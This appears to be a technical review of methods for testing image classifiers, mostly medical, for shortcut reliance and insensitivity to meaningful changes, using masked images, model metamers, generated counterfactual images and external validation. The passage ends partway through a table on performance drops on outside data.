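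When the lungs in a chest image are blacked out, neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" is correct. The image belongs in what Tramèr and colleagues call the "garbage class", so an unchanged answer does not count as a missed change. The test is still worth running, because a classifier that can still predict the original labels accurately without the lungs must be using something else in the image.

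Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. They trained some networks on whole images, some on only the lungs, and some on everything except the lungs. Even when a rectangle covering the lungs was blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and X-ray view had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60, respectively.

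Those networks were trained on images without lungs, so their results show that the rest of the picture predicts the disease, but not that a normal classifier relies on it. Networks trained on whole images provide better evidence, because they did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs. Part of this gap comes from real signs of disease, since fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and cutting along their exact outline can leave it in the "no lungs" image. Results on the lungs alone improved a lot when the researchers kept a whole rectangle around them. The researchers also asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images to find out what a person could still diagnose.

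The same method gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while those given only the area outside a rectangle around it had an AUC of 0.44, about the level of guessing. When Sourget and colleagues removed the disc along its exact outline instead, the AUC was 0.58, but the shape of the hole may have helped the networks detect glaucoma.

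*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that repeatedly blanks out the pixels that matter least to a network's score, until only a small set remains. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-20 classified 92.5% of the test images correctly, both when they were complete and when 95% of their pixels were blank. Four people who looked at images reduced this way were right 19.2% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, 9% of an image was enough, on average, for a network called Inception v3 to be 90% confident. In a picture of a traffic light, those pixels were in the sky.

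A set of pixels can be enough for an answer without being what the network normally uses. The program uses the network's own scores to pick one set out of an enormous number. Another network trained the same way classified only 26% of one ResNet-18's remnants correctly. Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are still real regularities in the data, because new networks trained only on remnants were about as accurate on new remnants as ordinary networks are on whole images. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the program chose the pixels to support the first network's answer, so their arrangement may reveal that answer. By comparison, networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels were right about half the time.

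The result is most useful for suggesting minimal pairs. If the sky alone produces the answer "traffic light", testers can erase the traffic light, leave the sky, and see whether the answer remains. Carter and colleagues also found two partial remedies that made the networks need more of the image: averaging several networks, and blanking out a random fifth of the pixels in both training and use. The blanking lowered ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

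### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Removing pixels reveals how little a network needs. One can also ask how different an image may become before the network registers any difference at all. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph, say of a dog, and record its activations, the numbers that one chosen stage of the network produces.
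2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels in small steps until that stage produces nearly the same numbers.
3. Check that the match is much closer than between two unrelated images, and that the network gives both images the same class.
4. Ask people to put the new image into one of 16 categories.

The new image is called a model metamer. Because each later stage depends on the output of the matched stage, the later stages match too, and the network cannot distinguish the two images. If the network were invariant only to changes that don't affect human perception, people would still see a dog in the new image.

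People mostly recognised the metamers from early stages. For the last stages, they did little better than chance in all ten of the standard vision networks in the main experiments, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the labels are not the cause. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. This fits the evidence, which Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged, that matching two different-looking images is harder in a robust network. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so a robustness score cannot replace this test.

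It is less clear how much this matters for a classifier in use. No scanner or camera will produce these images, and most of them belong in the garbage class, so they can't be used to estimate a missed-change rate. They do show that a classifier can confidently answer "dog" when the picture contains nothing like a dog, which is a good reason to have a separate program reject unsuitable images. The method also needs access to the network's internal numbers, which a hospital that buys a finished product rarely has. A developer could make the test more realistic by starting from a healthy X-ray instead of noise, changing it until the network's internal numbers match those for an X-ray with a nodule, and asking radiologists what they see. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers.

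### Familiar objects with a part too many

Vision-language models have a form of over-invariance that comes from relying too much on what things usually look like. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images of animals, logos, flags, game boards and similar subjects, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers were the familiar ones, such as four legs for the dog. On yes-or-no questions about the altered images, such as whether the five-legged animal had four legs, they were right 25% of the time, a missed-change rate of about 75%.

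The models' image encoders probably captured the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of such encoders got 95% of the leg counts right. As in the invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues, the information was present but had no effect on the answer. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, so the background contributed to the error. Vo and colleagues found similar results for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

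Newer models still have the problem. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and checked each pair by hand. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
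| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given separately | 64.6% |

Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures but did worse than average on altered ones. Across all models, 39.1% of the answers to altered pictures were the familiar number and 11.4% were another wrong number, so inability to count explains only a small part of the failure. The average accuracy on altered pictures, 49.5%, is much higher than the 17% in the 2025 study, but the two studies used different pictures, so the difference does not measure progress.

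When a part was missing, the models gave the familiar number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when there was an extra part. A test that only adds parts would have made these models look much better than they are. Telling the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8. The main test had reasoning switched off and included only two commercial models, so it doesn't measure how well the largest ones do with reasoning on.

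The results from unrealistic images, such as four-eared rabbits, matter most for real cases that are rare, such as a patient whose heart is on the right side of the chest or who has had a lung removed. A hospital that uses a vision-language model should include some of these cases in its minimal pairs. The results matter less for ordinary changes, such as a traffic light turning green, because these don't conflict with what a model learned in training.

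### When the pairs themselves are at fault

A bad pair can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Editing traces are especially dangerous when the edited images are also used for training. If every edited X-ray has the label "no device", the traces become a new shortcut, and the retrained classifier will pass the test that should expose it. Developers can reduce this risk by editing in both directions, so that both classes contain edited images. Testers can also train a small network to distinguish edited images from untouched ones. If it succeeds, the edited images contain traces that the classifier could also use.

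An edit may also change more than intended. When Kumar and colleagues used PRISM to turn an enlarged heart into a normal one, it also removed the patient's pacemaker. If a classifier's answer then changed, the missing pacemaker might be the reason. In another X-ray, removing the devices made the patient look more female. PRISM also garbles the small text in the corners, which could affect the answer because the COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues reacted strongly to letters on the film. Copying back the original pixels outside the edited region prevents most of these side effects, but it can leave a visible seam, so the control images need the same seam. Causal image generators are designed to avoid the problem by modelling which attributes should change together.

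Labels are the hardest part to get right. Vo and colleagues rejected debatable pictures, yet people working under a time limit scored about 45% in the worst case and 96% in the best. When people score that low, a model's error may just mean that the picture is hard. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small for this reason, and had 25 people judge each picture. But a majority vote can still hide a lot of disagreement, because a picture that 13 people got right counts the same as one that all 25 got right.

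In medical images, the pairs that experts disagree about are often the subtle ones, such as those where an editor has only partly erased a nodule. Leaving them out makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so testers should report how many pairs they dropped. They can still use the disputed pairs to test a weaker requirement. If the experts agree that the edit reduced the evidence of a nodule, the classifier's nodule score should fall, even if they disagree about whether the answer should change.

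## Testing with counterfactual images from generative models

A new scanner can change an X-ray's contrast, sharpness, noise and borders all at once, while a brightness filter imitates only one of these changes. A generative model, a network trained on example images to produce new ones, can learn the whole combination from X-rays taken on that scanner. Testers can then use the model to make a counterfactual image, which shows how the same chest might have looked on the new scanner. They can also change a patient's apparent age, remove the visible signs of a disease, or cover a road with snow. These images can reveal both over-sensitivity and over-invariance.

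The generator is also a neural network with flawed training data, so it can introduce errors of its own. PRISM, for example, removed a pacemaker while shrinking a heart. When the classifier's prediction changes, or fails to change, the cause may be an error in the generated image.

### Infer, change, decode

A causal generative model starts from a diagram of which attributes influence which. The attributes with an arrow to the image are its parents. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, used two parents for chest X-rays, the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. The model represents everything else about the image, such as the shape of the ribs, with latent variables, which are numbers it infers from the image itself. It then makes a counterfactual in three steps:

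1. Infer the latent variables from the image and its recorded attributes.
2. Set one attribute to a new value, such as a different scanner.
3. Decode a new image from the same latent variables and the new attribute.

If $f$ produces an image from latent variables $u$ and parent values $p$, and $\tilde{p}$ contains the new value, the counterfactual is

$$\tilde{x} = f\bigl(f^{-1}(x, p),\, \tilde{p}\bigr).$$

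In an invented example, suppose a pixel's brightness is $100 + 20u$ on scanner A and $120 + 15u$ on scanner B, where $u$ depends only on the patient's tissue and averages zero. A brightness of 130 on scanner A means $u = 1.5$. Changing only the scanner leaves $u$ the same, so the model predicts a brightness of $120 + 15 \times 1.5 = 142.5$ on scanner B.

Stammel and colleagues used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into latent variables at several levels of detail and then decodes it. Reusing these variables when changing the scanner is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy, but training does not guarantee that they are free of traces of the old scanner. If those traces remain, the decoded image will still look partly like the old scanner's. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in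 which the model reproduces images well but ignores the attributes.

The diagram also determines what else changes when a tester requests an edit. If it contains an arrow from sex to lung size, then changing a man's recorded sex to female should also make the lungs smaller. Without the arrow, the woman in the generated image keeps the man's lung size. Both versions are valid, but they test different things, so a tester has to know which one the generator produces.

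### Editing one region of an X-ray

Text-guided editing needs no such diagram. A diffusion model adds noise to an image, then removes it in many small steps guided by a written prompt. These models learn shortcuts too. Most X-rays with a chest drain also show a pneumothorax, so an earlier tool called LANCE tended to remove both when prompted to remove only the pneumothorax.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses two masks to deal with this. The edit mask marks the region where the prompt applies, such as the pocket of air. The keep mask marks what must stay unchanged, such as the drain, and the program copies the original back into that region after every step. Everywhere else, the model may adjust the image without following the prompt, which prevents visible seams around the edit. A separate network then compares the change in the image with the change in its description,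 and the program discards edits where the two do not match.

The researchers removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays and left the hospital's markings in place. They also removed the pneumothorax from 628 X-rays and kept the drains. Their real test set had only 16 images with a drain but no pneumothorax, so the edits allowed a far larger test. They ran two classifiers on each set, one trained on data with the shortcut and one on data where the shortcut was weaker.

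| Disease and training data | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, strong shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, weaker shortcut | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, strong shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, weaker shortcut | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease", but the first COVID-19 classifier still reported the disease in 94.5% of them, and the first pneumothorax classifier in 82.1%. These figures are close to missed-change rates, and would equal them if the classifiers had recognised the disease in every original image. The earlier study of letters on COVID-19 X-rays did not include such a test for over-invariance.

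The second classifier in each pair is a control. If editing traces had caused the errors, both classifiers should have failed. The COVID-19 control did no worse on edited images than on real ones, which is good evidence that the edits were sound. But a classifier that answers "no disease" more often would also do well on the edited images, because none of them show diseased patients. The pneumothorax control lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it still relied a little on drains, but leftover traces of air in the edited images could have the same effect.

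Masks work well for objects with a definite location, but someone has to outline the disease and the drain in every image. They are of little use for a change of scanner, which affects every pixel.

### Redrawing a whole road scene

Weather also affects every pixel, and so tools for driving usually redraw the entire picture. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, combined three existing models into one pipeline:

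1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example "a road with two cars during cloudy weather".
2. A language model picks out the words that can change without affecting the correct label, here the weather.
3. It proposes alternatives, such as snow or sunset.
4. It rewrites the caption with one or more of them.
5. A diffusion model draws the new scene, following the outlines of the original so that objects stay in place.

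None of this requires training a new generator for each kind of weather. The weakness is that the program keeps the original label, so if redrawing the image removes the labeled object, the classifier appears to have made an error.

Baresi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check whether the generated images had kept their labels. For ImageNet, 299 of 300 randomly chosen images had (99.7%). Among 100 images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, 82.7% had. These results are hard to reconcile. The ResNet-18 misclassified 53% of the generated images, so if 17.3% of those had lost their label, at least 9% of all generated images had. The random sample should then have contained about 28 such images, but it contained one. The two checks used different questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The second figure is the safer guide for testers because it concerns the images that would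 be reported as failures.

The reported error rates on the original images, 1.5% to 5.3% for the three networks tested, are also puzzling, because ResNet-18 normally misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images. The gap between these rates and the 47% average on generated images is therefore probably too large, even after Baresi and colleagues lower that average to 39% to account for invalid images.

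In a driving test, researchers used a generative model to redraw scenes from SHIFT, a synthetic dataset, and then tested a network that assigns every pixel to a class. Roads were preserved in 98.9% of the images checked and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6% (11 of 13). The network's error rate on pedestrians was 34 percentage points higher in the redrawn scenes. Some of these errors may actually be correct classifications, because the generator had painted over the pedestrian but the original label remained. Retraining on such images would teach the network to detect pedestrians where there are none, such as on empty road.

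In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used generated scenes to predict crashes. They took video from a driving simulator and had Stable Diffusion XL redraw each frame with a slightly different background, with snow, or with a narrower lane. The direction of the lane stayed the same, so a steering network should give nearly the same angle. If the angle changed too much, their program predicted a crash.

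The snow test did best. It predicted 141 of 196 crashes, and 66.2% of its warnings were correct, compared with 37.1% for the next-best method and 15.0% for DeepRoad. But the comparison is uneven, because the snow test was run on 480 crash-free cases and the other methods on about 2,800 to 4,300. The snow test raised false alarms in 15% of its crash-free cases, compared with 6.4% for the next-best method. If it had kept that rate on the 2,848 crash-free cases used to test the next-best method, only about 25% of its warnings would have been correct. Zhang and colleagues also don't report having people check the redrawn frames. If redrawing made a lane narrower, slightly different steering could be reasonable.

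| Approach | What the tester provides | Best suited to | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model (Stammel and colleagues) | A diagram and the new attribute value | Scanner, age, sex | Changes too little, or changes related attributes |
| Masked editing (Pérez-García and colleagues) | A prompt and outlines of regions | Lesions, drains, devices | Leaves traces of the edit |
| Whole-scene redrawing (Baresi and colleagues) | A task description | Weather, light, surroundings | Loses small objects |

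### Generated scanners compared with real ones

Images generated to look as if they came from another scanner are useful for testing a classifier if its results on them predict its results on real images from that scanner. To test this, Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest, which has over 160,000 chest X-rays, and four-category breast density classifiers on EMBED, which has over 290,000 mammograms.

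They trained each classifier on one group of images only, such as those from one make of scanner, and measured its performance on held-out images from the same group. They then measured how far performance changed in three other tests:

- **Real images** from the other group, such as a different scanner.
- **Counterfactual images**, in which the generator had changed the scanner, the recorded sex, or both.
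- **Simple alterations** of the original test images: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

The real images came from different patients, so the researchers selected them to match the original test set. The two X-ray sets had the same mix of age groups and pneumonia cases, and the two mammogram sets had the same mix of density categories. This matching rules out an older or sicker second group as the only reason performance fell.

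The classifiers were a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each trained with three random seeds. There were 18 classifiers for the scanner test on X-rays and 18 for recorded sex, or 36 together. Another nine classifiers for mammograms were each tested on three new scanners, giving 27 comparisons. The table shows how closely the change in each artificial test tracked the change on real images. A correlation of 1 would mean the two changes rise and fall exactly in proportion.

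| Change | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Counterfactual change in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (X-ray) | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex (X-ray) | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex (X-ray) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner (mammogram) | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

For X-rays, performance dropped on Philips images and rose on images from the other make, IDC. The counterfactual images reproduced both changes, but the simple alterations missed the rise. On Philips images, the counterfactual estimate of average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how many flagged patients are really ill) was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. On IDC images, blurring did as well as the generator, with an error of 0.031 compared with 0.032.

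The high correlations do not mean that the method can pick the most robust classifier. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of results that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The scanner test has 153 pairs, and 81 of them compare a classifier facing Philips images with one facing IDC images. A method that predicted only that the first group loses and the second gains would get all 81 right. If it guessed the other 72, its tau would be about 81/153, or 0.53. The reported tau is 0.49. So the generator showed which scanner would cause trouble, but there is no clear sign that it ranked the classifiers for a given scanner better than chance. For combined changes, the reported tau is 0.83 and the same calculation with four groups gives 0.77, so the method may have a modest ability to rank classifiers there.

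Another weakness appeared in mammography, where performance on the Senograph 2000D scanner fell much further on real images than on counterfactual ones. The counterfactual estimate of the drop was off by 0.031 AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 error of the best simple alteration. On another scanner, the Clearview CSm, it was off by only 0.003. A hospital moving to the Senograph would have expected performance to fall, but by much less than it did.

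The generator's training set also affects what we can conclude from the results. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from all the scanners in each experiment, including those that were new to the classifiers. They used no disease labels and no images of the test patients. The method therefore saves a hospital the work of diagnosing hundreds of patients on the new scanner, but the hospital still needs many unlabelled images from that scanner and can't use the method until it has them.

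This also makes the comparison with simple alterations somewhat unequal. Each alteration had one fixed strength for every classifier and scanner, while the generator had learned from the target scanner's images. A fairer comparison would use those images to adjust brightness, contrast and sharpness until the altered X-rays matched the target scanner's on average. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations represent common practice and do not cover all the alternatives.

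### Changing a patient's age and sex

The scanner study compares average performance, so it can miss individual predictions that change in opposite directions. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) looked at predictions for individual patients. They generated 16 versions of each chest X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and ran a classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on every version.

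They define a counterfactual flip rate, which is the flip rate averaged over all the generated versions. Let $d(x)$ be the yes-or-no answer at the operating threshold, and $\tilde{x}_i(a)$ the version of image $i$ with age and sex set to $a$. For $N$ patients,

$$\text{counterfactual flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{d(\tilde{x}_i(a)) \neq d(x_i)\}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the chosen ages and sexes. A patient whose answer changes in 4 of the 16 versions contributes 0.25.

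The interventional risk, which does require disease labels, is the average loss on the generated versions:

$$R_{\text{IE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\ell\bigl(g(\tilde{x}_i(a)), y_i\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the classifier's score, $y_i$ is the true label and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary risk is the same average on the original images.

To see whether these measures detect bias, the researchers added one deliberately. They raised the log odds of disease by a fixed amount for every female patient. An increase of 1 turns a score of 30% into 54%. Calculating the AUC separately for men and women would not reveal this. These are the results on 5,180 X-rays from CheXpert:

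| Added to women's log odds | Ordinary risk | Interventional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

Interventional risk rose with each increase in bias, but ordinary risk did not reveal the bias until it was very large. The flip rate also rose. For a classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on another collection, MIMIC-CXR, it went from 14.3% with no added bias to 24.3% with the largest bias.

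In the first row of the table, interventional risk is 0.150 higher than ordinary risk before anyone adds a bias. This gap does not by itself show that the classifier already depended on age and sex. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that, with a correct causal model, the average score over all patients redrawn as women equals the average over real women. The same is true of the average loss when disease is equally common in both groups. Their test set had equal numbers of men and women, with equal rates of disease, so redrawing everyone once as a man and once as a woman should leave the average loss roughly unchanged, even if the classifier relied heavily on sex.

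That leaves three likely sources for the gap. The generated ages are spread evenly from 20 to 90, probably unlike those of real patients, and the classifier may do worse at the extremes. Lung size stays fixed when sex changes, which produces combinations few real patients have. The generator may also blur or distort the signs of fluid. The same argument applies to the steep rise further down the table. With a perfect generator and a realistic mix of ages, the added bias should have raised both risks by about the same amount.

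Testers can measure how much the generator contributes to the gap by having it redraw each patient's image with that patient's own recorded age and sex. If the loss on these copies were 0.544, imperfect redrawing alone would account for two thirds of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report this loss, but they warn that their measures depend on the generator's realism and should only supplement external testing.

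The absolute value of the interventional risk means little, but a developer can still use it to compare versions of one classifier with one generator. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between disease and sex or age. Out of nine total increases in bias, interventional risk rose in 8.66 on average and ordinary risk in 6.33. The flip rate is easier to interpret, because a classifier that ignored age and sex would score zero with a perfect generator, but part of the 14.3% may also be generator error.

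### Asking dermatologists what changed

All these tests start from an attribute that someone already suspects. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead started from the classifier's answers. They trained a generator to change an image of a skin lesion just enough to alter a classifier's answer, then asked dermatologists what was different. The journal version is titled *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

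The audit covered five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator was trained to make images that looked real, received the requested score from the classifier, and allowed the generator to recover the original. It made two versions of every image, one that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. Comparing one version with the other guards against flaws that the generator adds to every image, since both versions should contain them.

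Two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. They then independently examined about 100 pairs per classifier from each of the two image collections, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They wrote down in their own words every difference they saw.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Other differences had little to do with the lesion:

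- **Pinkness of the whole picture**, probably from lighting or the camera's colour settings.
- **Hair** on the surrounding skin, which usually made a dermoscopic picture look more benign to the classifiers.
- **Texture and brown spots** on the surrounding skin. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, so it is debatable whether a classifier should ignore them.

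Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that linking hairiness to the likelihood of melanoma is a mistake.

The researchers confirmed one finding without the generator by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with an ordinary formula and rerunning the classifiers. Pinker images got lower melanoma scores from the classifier DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. The shift lowered DeepDerm's score by up to 0.17, enough to change the answer for many borderline lesions. This is the most convincing result of the audit because a flaw in the generator cannot explain it. Most of the other attributes, such as irregular pigment networks, have no comparable formula, so the evidence for them still comes from generated images.

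The audit finds candidates for the specification but does not measure how often a classifier fails. The researchers kept only image pairs in which the classifier's answer changed, so the pairs can't give a meaningful flip rate. An attribute may also appear often because it is easy for the generator to produce. Some attributes stayed entangled. The skin around the lesion tended to be darker in the malignant versions, but the images don't show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to dim lighting. Training is also slow, taking between a week and a month for one generator on a single graphics processor.

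### Four checks on a generator

Before using a generator in a test, a team should establish that the intended attribute changes, that nothing else does, that reversing the change restores the original, and that experts cannot tell the result from a real image. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) showed how to measure the first three, using properties that hold in every causal model, called effectiveness, composition and reversibility.

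To check that the intended attribute has changed, a second network predicts that attribute, such as the scanner, from the generated image. If the tester asked for scanner B, the network should predict B. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this property is usually the hardest to measure without bias, because it ideally requires an oracle and the network is only a substitute. The network may itself rely on a shortcut. If it recognises scanner B by the lettering in the corner, a generator that changes only the lettering will pass.

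The generator should change only the intended attributes. The basic test is to request no change. Let $F(x, p, \tilde{p})$ be the image it produces from $x$ when the attributes go from $p$ to $\tilde{p}$. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines the composition error as the average pixel difference between $x$ and $F(x, p, p)$, which should be zero. Repeating the operation several times makes small distortions easier to see. A generator can pass this test and still change too much when it alters an attribute, so testers should also use the edited image to predict the attributes that should have stayed the same. Pérez-García and colleagues checked anatomy in this way by adding fluid to images of healthy lungs and having a network outline the lungs in the edited images. Its outlines overlapped the correct ones by 95.5% on the unedited images, 93.9% on images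 edited with their method, and about 80% on images edited with LANCE, which had evidently moved the lungs.

**Reversal restores the image.** The tester changes scanner A to B and back again, and compares the result with the original:

$$\text{reversal error} = \bigl\| x - F\bigl(F(x, p, \tilde{p}),\, \tilde{p},\, p\bigr) \bigr\|.$$

If a faint nodule disappears when the image is converted to scanner B's style, the generator has no information from which to restore it, and the missing nodule adds to the error. But a nodule that small may barely change an average over all pixels, so the comparison should also cover the region that matters for the diagnosis separately.

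A team has to report these measurements together because a useless generator can pass every check except the first. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversal.

Even a generator that passes all three tests can be wrong. In the earlier example, scanner B showed a brightness of $120 + 15u$. Suppose the generator has learned $120 - 15u$ instead. If $u$ is as often positive as negative, both formulas produce the same overall spread of brightness, so we cannot tell from scanner B's images which is right. The generator now changes the pixel with a brightness of 130 to 97.5 instead of 142.5. It still returns 130 when asked for no change or when converting to B and back, and its output still has a brightness typical of scanner B. A radiologist would notice if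 bone turned dark, but would not notice a subtler swap. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, which Stammel and colleagues list among their method's assumptions. Images of the same patient on both scanners would show which formula is correct.

**Experts cannot tell generated X-rays from real ones.** In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists judged whether each of 103 X-rays was real or generated, without knowing how many were generated. They also diagnosed generated and real images in separate rounds. The diagnosis task is more useful for a tester because an image may look real without showing the intended disease.

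The results of such tests depend on who takes them. *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* reports that heart specialists did no better than chance at spotting generated heart scans. But none of the nine had heard of the type of generator used, and their accuracy rose by about 20% in a second round. Showing experts two images of the same patient, one real and one altered, makes the test harder for the altered image to pass, since they can compare the two directly. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* used such pairs with medical students and doctors. Classifiers can respond to compression traces and other patterns that no expert sees, so passing the test doesn't make an image safe to use.

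Radiologists had not yet reviewed the images generated by Stammel and colleagues. The team chose their type of generator partly because it had outperformed others on the first three checks in an earlier benchmark. That is a reason to prefer it, but it provides little evidence of how the generator handles a particular scanner.

### When an answer changes, which network was wrong?

Suppose a hospital generates scanner B versions of 1,000 X-rays from scanner A, and a pneumothorax classifier changes its answer on 90 of them. (The numbers are invented.) The flip rate is 9%, but this includes the generator's mistakes. The testers can separate some of them in four steps:

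1. **Redraw the originals without changing the scanner.** On these copies, 50 answers differ from those on the real X-rays. Since nobody asked for any change, the generator caused these flips.
2. **Compare the copies with the scanner B versions.** Both have passed through the generator, and 60 answers differ between them. This gives a flip rate of 6%.
3. **Have radiologists read those 60 pairs.** They drop 15 in which the pneumothorax has faded or vanished in the scanner B version. That leaves 45, or 4.5%.
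4. **Run a second classifier** that has worked well on real images from scanner B. If it also fails on most of the 45, the generated images are probably at fault.

The first step also tests the classifier itself. If its answer changes on 50 nearly identical copies, it is rather fragile, even if the generator introduced the differences. But if its scores moved from 0.9 to 0.2, the generator has probably damaged something important in the images.

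If the generator adds a flaw only when it changes the scanner, and radiologists cannot see that flaw, only the fourth step may catch it, and only if the second classifier is sensitive to the same flaw. For changes with a known formula, such as the pink tint in the dermatology audit, testers can make the change directly and see whether the classifier responds the same way as it does to the generated images.

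A low flip rate needs the same scrutiny. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers had changed, the classifier might be robust, or the generator might have made the X-rays only slightly more like those of scanner B. The results for the Senograph 2000D are an example of generated images that were too easy for the classifier. Testers can compare noise, contrast and sharpness in the generated images with those in real images from the same scanner. If the generated images make up only half the difference between the two scanners' images, the flip rate is probably too low.

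## Checking the results on real images and in the whole system

Altered and generated images contain only the differences that a tester or a generator has captured, which is probably why the generated Senograph mammograms were too easy for the classifiers. Testers therefore have to run a classifier on real images from places that contributed no data to its development, and then in the car or hospital routine where its output will be used.

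### Images from places the developers never used

An external validation tests a finished classifier on images from a new source, such as another hospital, an unfamiliar make of scanner or, for a driving system, another city. These images must not have influenced the training, the tuning or the choice of threshold. If the developers started from a pretrained network, testers should also check that network's training data, which may include the public collection they plan to test on.

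Patients in outside images may be harder to diagnose, so a lower score on those images alone does not prove an invariance failure. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of large pneumothoraces and 70% of small ones. At the hospital that developed it, 80% of cases are large, so its sensitivity is $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 90\%$. At a second hospital only 40% are large, so its sensitivity is $0.4 \times 95 + 0.6 \times 70 = 80\%$. Its sensitivity to each size is the same at both hospitals, and the whole drop comes from the mix of patients. If the second hospital had measured 72%, the mix would explain 10 of the 18 points, and the testers would have to look for the cause of the other eight in the scanner, the positioning or the labels.

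Testers who have not labeled the size of every case can instead select outside images with the same mix as the original test set, as Stammel and colleagues did. The matched result helps explain the drop, but testers should also report the unmatched result because it reflects the performance that the second hospital's patients would experience.

The disease rate needs the same care. If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, about 69% of the patients it flags are ill when 20% of all patients have the disease, but only about 16% are ill when 2% have it. Both sites also have to use the same standard for a positive label. The hospitals in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues did not.

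### How far performance usually falls

The most-cited figures come from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They collected 83 studies published between 2015 and April 2021, which tested 86 algorithms on both internal and outside data. Performance fell for 70 of the 86 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of them, and by at least 0.10 for 21, or about a quarter. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full breakdown:

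| Change on outside data | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1.1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
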